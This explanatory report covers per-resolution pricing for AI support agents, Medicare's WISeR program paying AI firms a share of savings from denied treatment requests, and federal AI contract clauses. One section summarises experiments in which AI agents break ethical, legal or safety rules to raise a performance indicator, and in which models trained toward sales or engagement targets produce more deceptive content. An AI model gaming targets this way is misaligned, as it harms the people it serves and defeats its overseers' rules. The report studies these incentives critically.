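Fin, an AI agent from the company formerly called Intercom, costs 99 cents for each conversation it resolves. Salesforce bought the company for $3.6 billion in September 2026, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026). Salesforce's own Agentforce Help Agent costs $2 per resolution. Zendesk charges $1.50 for each resolution bought in advance and $2 otherwise, according to *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026). HubSpot adopted outcome-based pricing in April 2026 at half Fin's price, according to the software-industry newsletter Growth Unhinged (2026). Sierra negotiates each contract and doesn't publish a price.

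OpenAI has started letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. OpenAI trains its own models, so it could respond to lost fees by retraining them.

There don't seem to be reliable figures for the share of AI sales that use outcome-based pricing, but two surveys measured how many companies use it. The consulting firm Bain found that only about 10% of the companies it studied rely on it. In the investment firm ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey of more than 300 software executives, 23% of companies used it, up from 18% six months earlier. Companies in that survey combined 1.7 pricing models on average, so some of the 23% may earn very little from outcome-based pricing.

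Bain thinks outcome-based pricing has become established only in customer support. The vendor and customer can usually observe a resolved conversation, credit it to the AI agent and define it in a contract. In marketing or hiring, they would argue about who caused the result.

### The case for paying by result

A vendor that charges for access gets paid even when its product fails. The benefits vendor, for example, would keep its monthly fee even if the assistant handed off every query. If it charged 99 cents per resolved query instead, it would collect nothing. Paying by result therefore gives the vendor a reason to avoid needless handoffs, even without a separate penalty for them.

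Paying for each result also gives the vendor a reason to improve the product, because failed attempts use computing power that it can't bill for. If each attempt costs 30 cents and half of them succeed, the vendor spends 60 cents per paid result. If three quarters succeed, it spends 40 cents.

Fin's early customers benefited from this arrangement, while Intercom initially lost money on each resolution. Intercom charged 99 cents per resolution although it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*. It later reached profit margins typical of software, which cheaper models may partly explain.

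Salesforce made a similar concession. Mansfield, who advises companies on software purchases, points out that it used to charge $2 per conversation and now charges $2 only for a resolution. Salesforce reports that its agents resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. A customer with that success rate would pay an average of $1.40 per inquiry instead of $2, and Salesforce could recover the difference only by resolving more inquiries.

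Vendors that charge for each employee who uses their software have a conflict of interest, according to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. If their AI works well, the customer needs fewer employees and buys fewer licenses. Sierra is promoting its own pricing, but the argument is sound.

These advantages depend on the vendor losing its fee when the agent fails. The vendor loses the fee if the customer asks for a human. If the customer gives up or believes a wrong answer, whether the vendor gets paid depends on how the contract defines a resolution.

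### When silence counts as success

The table compares four vendors' terms, taken from Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Zendesk's guide to its billing tiers, Sierra's description of its pricing, and a Salesforce executive's answers to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*.

| Vendor | Price per resolution | Customer who stops replying | Customer who moves to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
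| Fin | $0.99 | Counts as resolved if Fin's last message was an answer | Usually free |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | Counts as resolved after two hours in chat or 10 minutes by voice, unless the last feedback was negative | Free unless the last feedback was positive |
| Zendesk | $1.50 or $2 | Counts as resolved after 72 hours if a language model judges that the agent met the request | Free |
| Sierra | Negotiated | Depends on the contract | Usually free |

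Under Fin's terms, the purchaser pays for an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves in frustration without asking for more help, but not if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a human. For companies that use Fin with another firm's help desk, 24 hours of silence also counts as an assumed resolution.

Some of the detailed rules create odd incentives. Under one setting, a conversation counts as resolved even if the customer asks for a person, is asked for more information and then gives up. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer leaves, its vendor earns nothing, whereas it would have earned 99 cents for an answer. The benefits assistant often needs to ask about someone's income or household before it can tell whether they qualify, so a vendor on these terms would make more money if the assistant guessed instead of asking.

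Salesforce's formal definition of a billable conversation is looser than its advertising. At launch, Salesforce promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the executive replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer left. Salesforce charges $2 for a conversation of at least two turns that ends in silence. A conversation with an unhappy customer is free only if they say they're unhappy or ask for a human.

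A comparison by CX Foundation (2026) incorrectly lists Salesforce as counting a resolution when the customer says that the agent solved the problem. The test Salesforce uses is much less strict.

Zendesk has the most demanding published rule of the four. Since May 2026, it has divided the conversations that its AI finishes alone into "verified" resolutions, which pass the language model's check, and "contained" ones, which don't. It charges only for verified resolutions. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* criticizes rivals that log a resolution after a short silence whether or not the customer got what they needed. Zendesk isn't neutral, but the criticism fits the terms above.

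Still, Zendesk's model evaluates the text of the conversation. It would probably pass a clear, polite refusal that misapplied the benefits rules, unless it had the rules and applied them correctly. Zendesk also runs the check itself and earns at least $1.50 each time a conversation passes.

The success rates on vendors' dashboards can also mislead purchasers. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the company's reported automation rate now includes contained resolutions. If 60% of an agency's conversations were verified resolutions and another 15% were contained, this change would have raised the reported rate from 60% to 75% without any improvement in the answers. Fin's average resolution rate of 76% and Salesforce's 70% also depend on each company's own definition, so they don't show which agent is better.

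Other definitions of a resolution require more than the customer's silence. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer and a language model's approval. Crescendo, another vendor in CX Foundation's comparison, requires that the ticket is closed and that the customer's satisfaction rose during the conversation.

None of these rules would reliably catch a wrongful refusal. Someone wrongly told that they don't qualify for a benefit may well reply "OK, thanks", which Fin counts as a *confirmed* resolution. In the benefits example, ten such conversations would cause $10,000 of harm and add $9.90 to the agency's bill.

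Bain suggests asking who carries the quality risk. If the vendor gets paid whether or not its work creates value, the purchaser is buying an output, such as a draft or a recommendation, rather than an outcome. By that test, a resolution inferred from a customer's silence is partly an output, because the vendor carries the risk only for failures that customers complain about, and the purchaser carries the rest.

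### How the fee changes the assistant's threshold

Suppose the agency stops paying a monthly fee and instead pays the vendor 99 cents for each query the assistant answers. The vendor neither earns nor loses money on a handoff. Each wrongful refusal still carries a $1,000 penalty, but the agency checks answers at random and detects only 1% of wrongful refusals.

If the assistant has a probability p of being right when it tells someone that they don't qualify, the vendor's expected gain from giving that answer is

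$0.99 − (1 − p) × 1% × $1,000

This assumes that the vendor keeps its fee for a wrong answer, as it would if the person left without complaining. The gain is positive whenever p is above about 90%. The right threshold is 99.5%, because a handoff costs $5 and a wrong answer causes $1,000 of harm.

For instance, if the assistant's answer has a 95% chance of being right, the vendor earns 99 cents and expects to pay 50 cents in penalties, so it expects to make 49 cents by answering. But the expected harm from the answer is $50, ten times the harm from a handoff.

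The next table shows how other terms would change the threshold. It leaves out the vendor's running costs and any cap on penalties.

| Terms | Confidence above which the vendor gains by refusing someone |
|---|---|
| Fee only | Any |
| Fee, refunded after every wrong answer | Any |
| Fee and a $1,000 penalty, 1% detected | 90% |
| The same, with the fee refunded after every wrong answer | 91% |
| Fee and a $1,000 penalty, 20% detected | 99.5% |
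| Fee and a $5,000 penalty, 20% detected | 99.9% |
| The same, with a $4 charge for each handoff | 99.5% |

Refunds (also called clawbacks) do little to discourage guessing. Even a full refund leaves the vendor with no fee, the same as a handoff, so it loses nothing by guessing. For the vendor to answer only when it is at least 99.5% confident, it would have to lose about 200 times its fee on each wrong answer.

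Longer reopening windows have the same limit if they only trigger refunds. Fin's is generous, because it cancels the charge whenever the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. In Easol's *Agent Resolved tickets and billing*, a ticket that the customer reopens isn't billable, and a resolution becomes final on a fixed date. But a person wrongly refused a benefit might not learn of the mistake for months, and might then phone the agency instead of returning to the chat.

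But a reopened conversation is also evidence of a mistake. Suppose one in ten people who are wrongly refused comes back, and the agency checks every reopened refusal. Combined with the random checks, this raises the detection probability from 1% to about 11%, and with a $1,000 penalty the threshold rises to 99.1%. The agency would gain far more from investigating these cases than from recovering 99 cents on each.

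At a 20% detection rate, which the agency could achieve by checking only refusals, a $1,000 penalty happens to produce the right threshold. The expected penalty is $200, about 200 times the vendor's 99-cent fee, and the $1,000 harm of a wrongful refusal is also 200 times the $5 harm of a handoff. But the vendor would still bear, on average, only a fifth of the harm from each wrongful refusal, so it would have too little reason to spend money on more accurate answers.

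Raising the penalty to $5,000 corrects that, if a court would enforce it. The assistant then becomes too cautious, because a handoff costs the vendor only its 99-cent fee but costs the agency $5. Charging the vendor another $4 for each handoff makes up the difference.

Under Zendesk Unlimited, a newer plan that was in early access in November 2026, prices start at 99 cents for each resolved customer issue, whether AI, a human or both resolved it. Because the vendor earns the same fee if a caseworker finishes the job, it has no reason to avoid handoffs by letting the AI guess. It also has no reason to limit needless handoffs, and the agency pays the fee on top of paying for its staff's time. Zendesk still evaluates each outcome to decide what counts.

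Riskified's terms come closer to making a vendor pay for its worst mistakes. The company approves online orders for shops, takes a percentage of each approved order and guarantees those orders against chargebacks, which are payments reversed by a bank after a dispute. Riskified can lose far more than its fee if it approves a fraudulent order, and it earns nothing if it rejects a good one. This works partly because chargebacks, unlike most wrongful refusals, can be detected without an audit.

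A vendor can also earn more for one answer than for another. When Fin screens sales prospects, it charges $9.99 for one that meets the customer's criteria and 99 cents for one that doesn't. If the benefits assistant had the same prices, its vendor would earn $9 more each time the assistant told someone that they qualified, so the vendor would have a stronger incentive to approve doubtful cases. A vendor paid for denials, as in the Medicare program in the next section, has the opposite incentive.

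Purchasers can negotiate many of these terms. Mansfield advises Salesforce's customers to put definitions and examples of a resolution in the order form, along with billing reports, a process for disputes and a remedy if the reported rate doesn't match their experience. Salesforce told Martin it can supply full transcripts to show that it applied its rules correctly. The agency could check transcripts like these against the benefits rules, since the transcripts alone wouldn't show whether an answer was right.

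Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over definitions, and Bain reports that many vendors already find outcome-based deals slow to negotiate and hard to bill. A small agency may not have the staff to negotiate them.

### Experiments on AI systems that pursue a target

The discussion so far has assumed that the vendor chose the threshold deliberately. An AI system given a target in its instructions, or rewarded in training for reaching one, may also reach it in bad ways that nobody at the vendor chose.

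Li, Fung and colleagues used ODCV-Bench (2025), a set of 40 simulated multi-step tasks, to test how targets in instructions affect AI agents. Each task measures the agent's performance by a key performance indicator, and the easiest way to improve that indicator is to break an ethical, legal or safety rule. One version of each task orders the agent to achieve the result, while the other only pressures it through the indicator. Comparing the two helps distinguish obedience to a bad order from misconduct the agent chooses itself.

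Across 12 models, the rate of violations ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine fell between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models in the test, had the highest rate, so greater ability didn't guarantee better conduct. The models often classified their own actions as unethical when researchers asked about them separately. A vendor therefore can't assume that an assistant will follow a rule under pressure just because it can identify violations of it.

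Because the researchers designed the tasks to make the target and the rule conflict, the rates don't predict how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary work. The models are also about a year old, but Gray Swan's test of newer ones, described earlier, found a similarly wide range of cheating rates.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when developers train models toward a target. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played the audience and chose between competing texts. The researchers then trained the two models on the winning texts and, in one version, also on the audience's comments.

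| Setting | Gain in the target | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

The models produced more harmful content despite instructions to stay truthful. These are relative changes, so the 188.6% increase could reflect a rare behavior that became somewhat less rare. The audience was also simulated, and real voters or shoppers might punish dishonesty more, or fail to notice it. Larger models with more safety training might respond differently.

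Neither experiment involved a contract, so neither measures how a vendor would respond to being paid for each result. But a vendor that charges per resolution could easily repeat the *Moloch's Bargain* procedure by training its assistant on conversations that ended in a billable resolution. Those conversations would include confident wrong refusals that people accepted without complaint, and the assistant might learn to give more of them. The agency could require the vendor to train only on answers checked against the benefits rules and to test each new version for wrong refusals before release.

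## Medicare's payments to AI companies for denied requests

In January 2026 Medicare began paying technology companies when they deny requests for medical treatment. Six companies use AI to help review doctors' requests, and each can earn up to a quarter of the estimated savings from a denial. Medicare also cuts their pay for inaccurate or late decisions, but this penalty competes with the reward for denying requests.

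The program is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, plans to continue it through 2031. It covers patients in original Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly instead of through a private insurer.

### How the companies review requests

Private insurers often require prior authorization, which means they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets approval beforehand. Original Medicare had rarely required it. WISeR introduced it for 13 services that the Trump administration considers prone to fraud or misuse, according to Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The services include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

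TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists the companies, each of which works in one state: Cohere Health (Texas), Genzeon (New Jersey), Humata Health (Oklahoma), Innovaccer (Ohio), Virtix Health (Washington) and Zyter (Arizona).

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives doctors two options. They can ask for approval in advance, and the company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Or they can treat the patient first, at the risk of not being paid, and bill Medicare, which holds the claim while the company checks the medical records.

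Little is public about the AI, but Humata Health describes its process in slides for doctors. If the AI finds that a request meets Medicare's criteria, the company approves it without human review. If the AI recommends a denial, a nurse or doctor reviews the case. This division is sensible because a wrong denial can hurt the patient, and it resembles having caseworkers check the benefits assistant's refusals. But Humata also aims to cut clinicians' review time per request by more than half.

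### What a denial pays

CMS calculates the payment for each denied request as

regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount that Medicare recently paid in the state when a patient received the service, adjusted to current local prices. It leaves out the patient's share of the bill. CMS uses an average because nobody knows what the doctor would have billed for a treatment that didn't happen. If the doctor has already treated the patient, CMS uses the amount on the denied claim instead.

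The discount is the share of claims for that service in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is meant to exclude savings Medicare was already making. The company's payment rate is 25% of what remains for every service.

The quality multiplier depends on a score that combines measures such as accuracy and timeliness. Suppose a treatment has a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 10%. Both figures are invented, but the multipliers are from CMS.

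| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment for one denial |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $225.00 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $213.75 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $202.50 |

An approval pays nothing, so the company has to cover the cost of reviewing approved requests out of what it earns from denials.

The discount doesn't fully exclude savings Medicare was already making. Suppose the company denies 100 of 1,000 requests, the same 10% rate at which Medicare denied claims in 2025. Medicare pays the company $22,500 for roughly no additional savings. The formula also doesn't subtract the cost of alternative care. A patient who can't get a steroid injection may need a different treatment, which Medicare might pay for.

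The payment rises with the price of the denied treatment, and the contract has no severity weights to account for the harm from a wrong denial. A company earns ten times as much for denying a $10,000 treatment as for denying a $1,000 one, even if patients need the cheaper one more urgently.

Medicare normally pays for reviews differently. It pays the regional contractors that process its claims the cost of reviewing them, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Medicare does pay some other contractors, called Recovery Auditors, a share of the overpayments they recover. But they review only claims that Medicare has already paid, so they can't delay a patient's treatment.

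### The safeguards

In CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the agency says that it designed the payments to discourage wrong denials. Companies may deny only what fails Medicare's existing coverage criteria, which WISeR doesn't change. CMS points to several other protections:

- A licensed clinician must review every denial.
- Doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like and discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.
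- CMS pays only once per patient and service, however many times the company denies the request. Since the company bears the cost of every resubmission, CMS argues, it has a reason to decide correctly the first time.
- The company loses its payment if it later approves the request or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal.
- CMS audits decisions and can withhold payments, demand a corrective action plan or remove a company from the program.

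Several of these protections are weaker than they sound. The clinician works for the company, which loses a fee when the clinician overrules the AI's recommendation to deny. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR, adds that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them.

A resubmitted request goes back to the company that denied it, which loses its payment if it admits a mistake. The ordinary Medicare appeals process is more independent, but a doctor can use it only after providing the treatment, billing for it and having Medicare deny the claim. Few doctors are likely to do that for an expensive implant.

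If the doctor or patient gives up, the company keeps its payment, so losing the fee penalizes only wrong denials that someone contests successfully. Some vendors of AI customer-service agents similarly get paid when a frustrated customer stops replying.

The rule of one payment per patient and service also has a time limit. Under the Participant Guide, a request made at least 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so a company could be eligible for a second payment for denying the same patient the same treatment. This matters for treatments patients need repeatedly. Tahir describes an Oklahoma rancher who had been getting a spinal injection every quarter for several years.

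Doctors can also earn an exemption. The first exemptions were due to start in July 2026, for doctors who had submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. The companies can set an easier standard but not a stricter one. Exemptions protect patients whose doctors follow the rules and save the companies from reviewing requests they would nearly always approve. But the companies' own decisions determine who qualifies. For a doctor who submits ten requests, two denials are enough to prevent an exemption, and CMS pays nothing for denials of exempt doctors' requests.

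### How more denials can pay despite a lower score

The quality multiplier is the part of the contract most like a performance penalty. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), EFF published about 1,000 pages of records from its lawsuit, including a guide to the quality scores. EFF points out that a low score cuts payments by only 5–10%.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests for the $1,000 treatment and denies 300 of them. With a high quality score, it earns $67,500. If it denies 400 instead and its score falls below 60%, it earns $81,000, which is 20% more.

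| Denials per 1,000 requests | Quality multiplier | Company's payment | Change from 300 denials at full pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | $67,500 | None |
| 300 | 90% | $60,750 | 10% less |
| 334 | 90% | $67,635 | Almost none |
| 400 | 95% | $85,500 | 27% more |
| 400 | 90% | $81,000 | 20% more |
| 500 | 90% | $101,250 | 50% more |

The table assumes that every case is worth the same, that all the denials stand and that extra denials cost nothing to review. Under these assumptions, a company needs only about 11% more denials to make up for the largest cut. Once its score is below 60%, further mistakes don't reduce the multiplier. The benefits contract has a similar problem, because further mistakes don't add to the penalties once the vendor reaches its cap.

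If the original 300 denials stand, about 67 of the extra 100 would have to be overturned to erase the company's gain. If only a third of the extra denials were overturned, the company would still earn about 10% more than it did at first.

Denials also add review costs, because they take up a clinician's time and may lead to resubmissions. If each denial cost the company $50 more than an approval, the gain from moving to 400 denials would fall from 20% to about 16%. The gain would disappear if the extra cost reached $135 per denial.

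At $50, a company with a high quality score that cared only about money would deny any request where the denial had more than a 22% chance of standing. Wrong denials stand when nobody contests them, so the chance that the denial is correct can be even lower. If CMS could instead identify every wrong denial, and charged the company $1,000 for each one in addition to taking back the fee, the company would gain from a denial only if it was at least 86% sure that the denial was correct.

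A charge like this should depend on independent audits. If CMS charged companies each time they reversed their own denials, the companies would have even more reason to reject resubmissions.

The quality score also adds up points from different measures, so quick decisions can partly offset wrong ones. A separate minimum for accuracy would prevent that. Because the companies supply some of the data that CMS uses for the scores, CMS's own audits are especially important.

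None of this proves that any company denies requests to make money. Deliberately denying requests that meet Medicare's criteria would break the program's rules, and removal from the program could cost a company years of income. The threat of removal is probably stronger than the 10% cut, but that depends on whether CMS would actually remove a company, since it would then need someone else to review that state's requests.

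### Denials in the first three months

There don't seem to be published denial rates for all six companies. According to EFF, records on two of them show that they denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of the two, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved.

For comparison, private insurers denied between 2% and 25% of prior authorization requests in 2025, according to an analysis by the health research group KFF, reported in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). Virtix's denial rate was therefore at least twice the highest rate among those insurers.

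That comparison is concerning, but it isn't a fair test. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected many of them were unnecessary, so a high denial rate could be correct. Doctors were also new to the process, and companies can deny a request because of a technical error or missing documents. The company can be paid for that denial too, unless the doctor fixes the problem and gets an approval in time.

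About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't complete or fully tested and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. It said it had no other option because CMS had refused to delay the start. Innovaccer would have earned nothing from those approvals.

Virtix and Innovaccer had the same payment formula, so the formula can't explain the difference between them. Early on, technical readiness and how each company interpreted the criteria may have mattered more than the fee.

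### Delays and CMS's letters

Many requests also took much longer than three days. One went unanswered for 83 days, according to a status report in EFF's records. Doctors in Ohio complained that patients were in pain while they waited, and one reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number. So Innovaccer's plan to approve everything didn't guarantee quick treatment.

In Washington State, procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved, according to an April survey of 16 hospitals. Senator Cantwell's office, which published the results, says the hospitals also reported denials that were inconsistent with clinical criteria and lacked clear reasons. Hospitals lose income when Medicare denies their requests, so they aren't neutral, but they are well placed to see delays.

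CMS noticed problems quickly and wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. EFF's lawsuit later made the letters public. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes the letters and the replies.

| Company | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | On February 6, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
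| Zyter, Arizona | By February 27, it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said the problems were technical and didn't affect clinical reviews, that it had joined late, and that it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
| Virtix, Washington | On March 17, CMS cited blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | On February 20, CMS wrote that the company's online portal hadn't been working by February 5, the end of a one-month extension | No written reply in the released records |

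CMS told Innovaccer to submit a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold the company's payments if it missed the deadlines. Payments come only from denials, so this was a weak threat against a company that planned to approve everything.

CMS later required a plan from Virtix as well. It did so because Virtix had missed the 72-hour deadline for its decisions, according to *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a client note from the law firm Parker Poe.

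Most of these complaints are about late decisions, missing letters and a broken portal. Only the letter to Virtix questions the denials themselves. Late decisions are easy to count, but CMS can find a wrong denial only by having someone read the patient's records. If the quality scores also capture delays better than wrong denials, companies will have more reason to speed up their decisions than to make them more accurate. The letters cover only the first three months, though, and audits of accuracy take longer.

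Hanson also notes that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. They do show that CMS was monitoring the companies, which many purchasers don't do. But the public saw the letters only because of a lawsuit.

### The JAMA study

The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared the monthly use of WISeR services in the six pilot states with use in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Their data came from Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patients' electronic health records.

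Steroid injections for back pain, the most common WISeR service, fell 15% compared with the trend in other states, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of the other WISeR services fell about 20%.

Something else could have reduced treatment in those six states at the same time, so Neprash and Barnett looked at services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but left out. Use of those services didn't fall, which makes it much more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

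The effect weakened over time:

| Service | Drop in January–March 2026 | Drop in April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | About 21% | About 9% |
| Other WISeR services | 21% | 18% |

The companies may have fixed their early problems, or doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted to see. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett says doctors may be adapting quickly and questions whether the extra work is justified if it makes little difference to who gets care.

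The University of Minnesota says the study looked at original Medicare patients, but Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, says the counts weren't limited to people in Medicare. If Levin-Scherz is right, the drop among patients subject to WISeR was probably larger than the study found, because the counts also include people the program doesn't affect.

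Neprash says that the study can't determine whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It counts treatments, so the count falls equally whether a company correctly blocked a useless injection or wrongly blocked a useful one. Some of the missing treatments may only have been delayed. Doctors may never have requested others because they decided it wasn't worth the effort.

CMS could estimate the error rate for both denials and approvals by having independent clinicians review a random sample of requests without telling them what the company had decided. The review wouldn't cover requests that doctors never made, so researchers would also have to compare patients' pain, mobility and later medical care in the pilot states with those of patients elsewhere.

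The study also can't separate the effect of the payment formula from the rest of the program. The six states got prior authorization, AI-assisted review and payment for denials together, while the comparison states got none of them. Prior authorization alone would probably have reduced treatment somewhat. If CMS adds more states, it could randomly assign companies to receive either a fixed fee per review or a share of savings. Any consistent difference in error rates between the two groups would be much better evidence of the incentive's effect.

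### The challenge in Congress

The payment formula was also part of a legal dispute. In May 2026, GAO decided that CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating WISeR before it took effect. The law requires this for a new rule that substantially affects people outside the government.

GAO gave two main reasons. First, the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, because Medicare's regular contractors have to follow the companies' decisions. Second, the use of AI, together with payments based on reduced spending, could change which claims Medicare pays. GAO cited the American Medical Association's warning to CMS that paying companies by the volume of services they deny could lead them to deny necessary care.

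The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, argued that the notice was only guidance, that participation was voluntary and that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers. GAO answered that only the companies had volunteered. Doctors in the six states must accept a review either before or after treatment. GAO also acknowledged the requirement for clinician review and said WISeR's ultimate effect on coverage decisions was unclear. It was deciding whether the change *could* affect patients, so its decision isn't evidence that wrong denials have increased.

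The decision let opponents use a special procedure to try to repeal WISeR, but the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up the repeal. In June the House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the program. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so the next spending bill could still end the program.

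If WISeR survives, CMS may extend it to more companies, states and services. A planning document from June 2025, among the records EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. A wrong or late denial of cancer treatment could do far more harm than one of a routine injection, but under the current formula, the largest cut for poor quality would still be 10%.

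## What government AI contracts penalize

The US government's new standard terms for buying language models set no financial penalty for a wrong answer, whereas Medicare cuts a company's pay when its WISeR decisions score badly. The General Services Administration (GSA) published two drafts of these terms in 2026 before the final version. In the first draft, vendors faced a specific charge only for breaking rules on truthfulness and political neutrality.

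### What the GSA clause covers

The terms are in clause 552.239-7001, which took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so it applies as policy while formal rulemaking continues. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, AI agent or other product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It doesn't apply to AI that a vendor uses only internally. The second draft, from June, exempted models built into common products such as word processors, but the final version expressly covers AI-enabled document tools. The clause would cover the benefits assistant if a federal agency bought it through GSA, but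 not fraud-detection software that doesn't use a language model.

The clause overrides any vendor terms that conflict with it, including terms that users accept by clicking a button. It probably doesn't override the accuracy disclaimers in most vendors' contracts, though, because it requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective. A vendor can make those efforts and still refuse to guarantee any particular answer.

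The vendor has to pass the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data. That would include a model developer that runs its own model and receives the agency's queries, but not one that only publishes a model for others to download. The vendor must make its best efforts to vet its subcontractors and tell the government about any material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

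A wrong answer isn't necessarily a violation. If the benefits vendor found that its assistant had wrongly refused ten people in a month, it could probably argue that it had made reasonable efforts and had nothing to report.

### Model changes and government tests

A vendor has seven days to notify the government of a material change that makes a system's answers less truthful, increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. Suppose a model update raises wrongful refusals from 10 to 100 a month, or by about three a day. A vendor that noticed immediately could wait a week to report it, and in that week the assistant would wrongly turn away about 21 more people, causing $21,000 of harm.

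The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so a vendor that doesn't check its answers may never have to report anything. An agency that wants earlier warning could require the vendor to test every update and share the results.

The clause is more helpful when a vendor replaces a model. The vendor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy this, but warns that the time is of little use to buyers without their own test cases.

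The benefits agency could check about 1,000 refusals in 30 days. If it found no mistakes, the rule of three would show only that fewer than 0.3% of refusals were wrong, or fewer than 15 a month. In 15 days it could check 500, and finding no mistakes would show only that there were fewer than 30 a month. Neither check is enough to show that the new model makes fewer than ten wrongful refusals a month. The side-by-side comparison described earlier would be a better use of the time.

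Many vendors don't decide when a model retires. If another company decides, the vendor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available. Zava gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced its November 30, 2026 retirement 61 days ahead, so an agency buying through another vendor would have had at least 54 days' notice.

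The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. It can test the system its staff actually use, with the same settings, which is useful because a vendor's demonstration may use a different version or different instructions. The vendor must make its best efforts to provide the tools for this testing.

AI agents must supply a record of their intermediate steps, including retrieved sources, to the extent the system records them. The record could help the benefits agency find wrongful refusals, because a reviewer could see whether the assistant had looked up the current rule. But when the contract ends, the vendor must delete the government's data unless told otherwise, so the agency should save its own copy of the records first.

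### The Unbiased AI Principles

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called "woke AI". Under its two "Unbiased AI Principles", language models that the government buys should be truthful and politically neutral. The order also directed agencies to charge a vendor for decommissioning costs (the expense of removing a system) if they ended its contract because it had not complied after a reasonable time to fix the problem. In December the White House budget office told agencies, in the memorandum described earlier, to add the principles to their purchasing policies.

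GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), turned this into a contract term. The draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was truthful and didn't favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". If the government ended a contract for cause because the vendor had failed to follow the principles, the vendor owed reasonable decommissioning costs. The draft set no limit on those costs and, unlike the executive order, gave the vendor no time to fix the problem.

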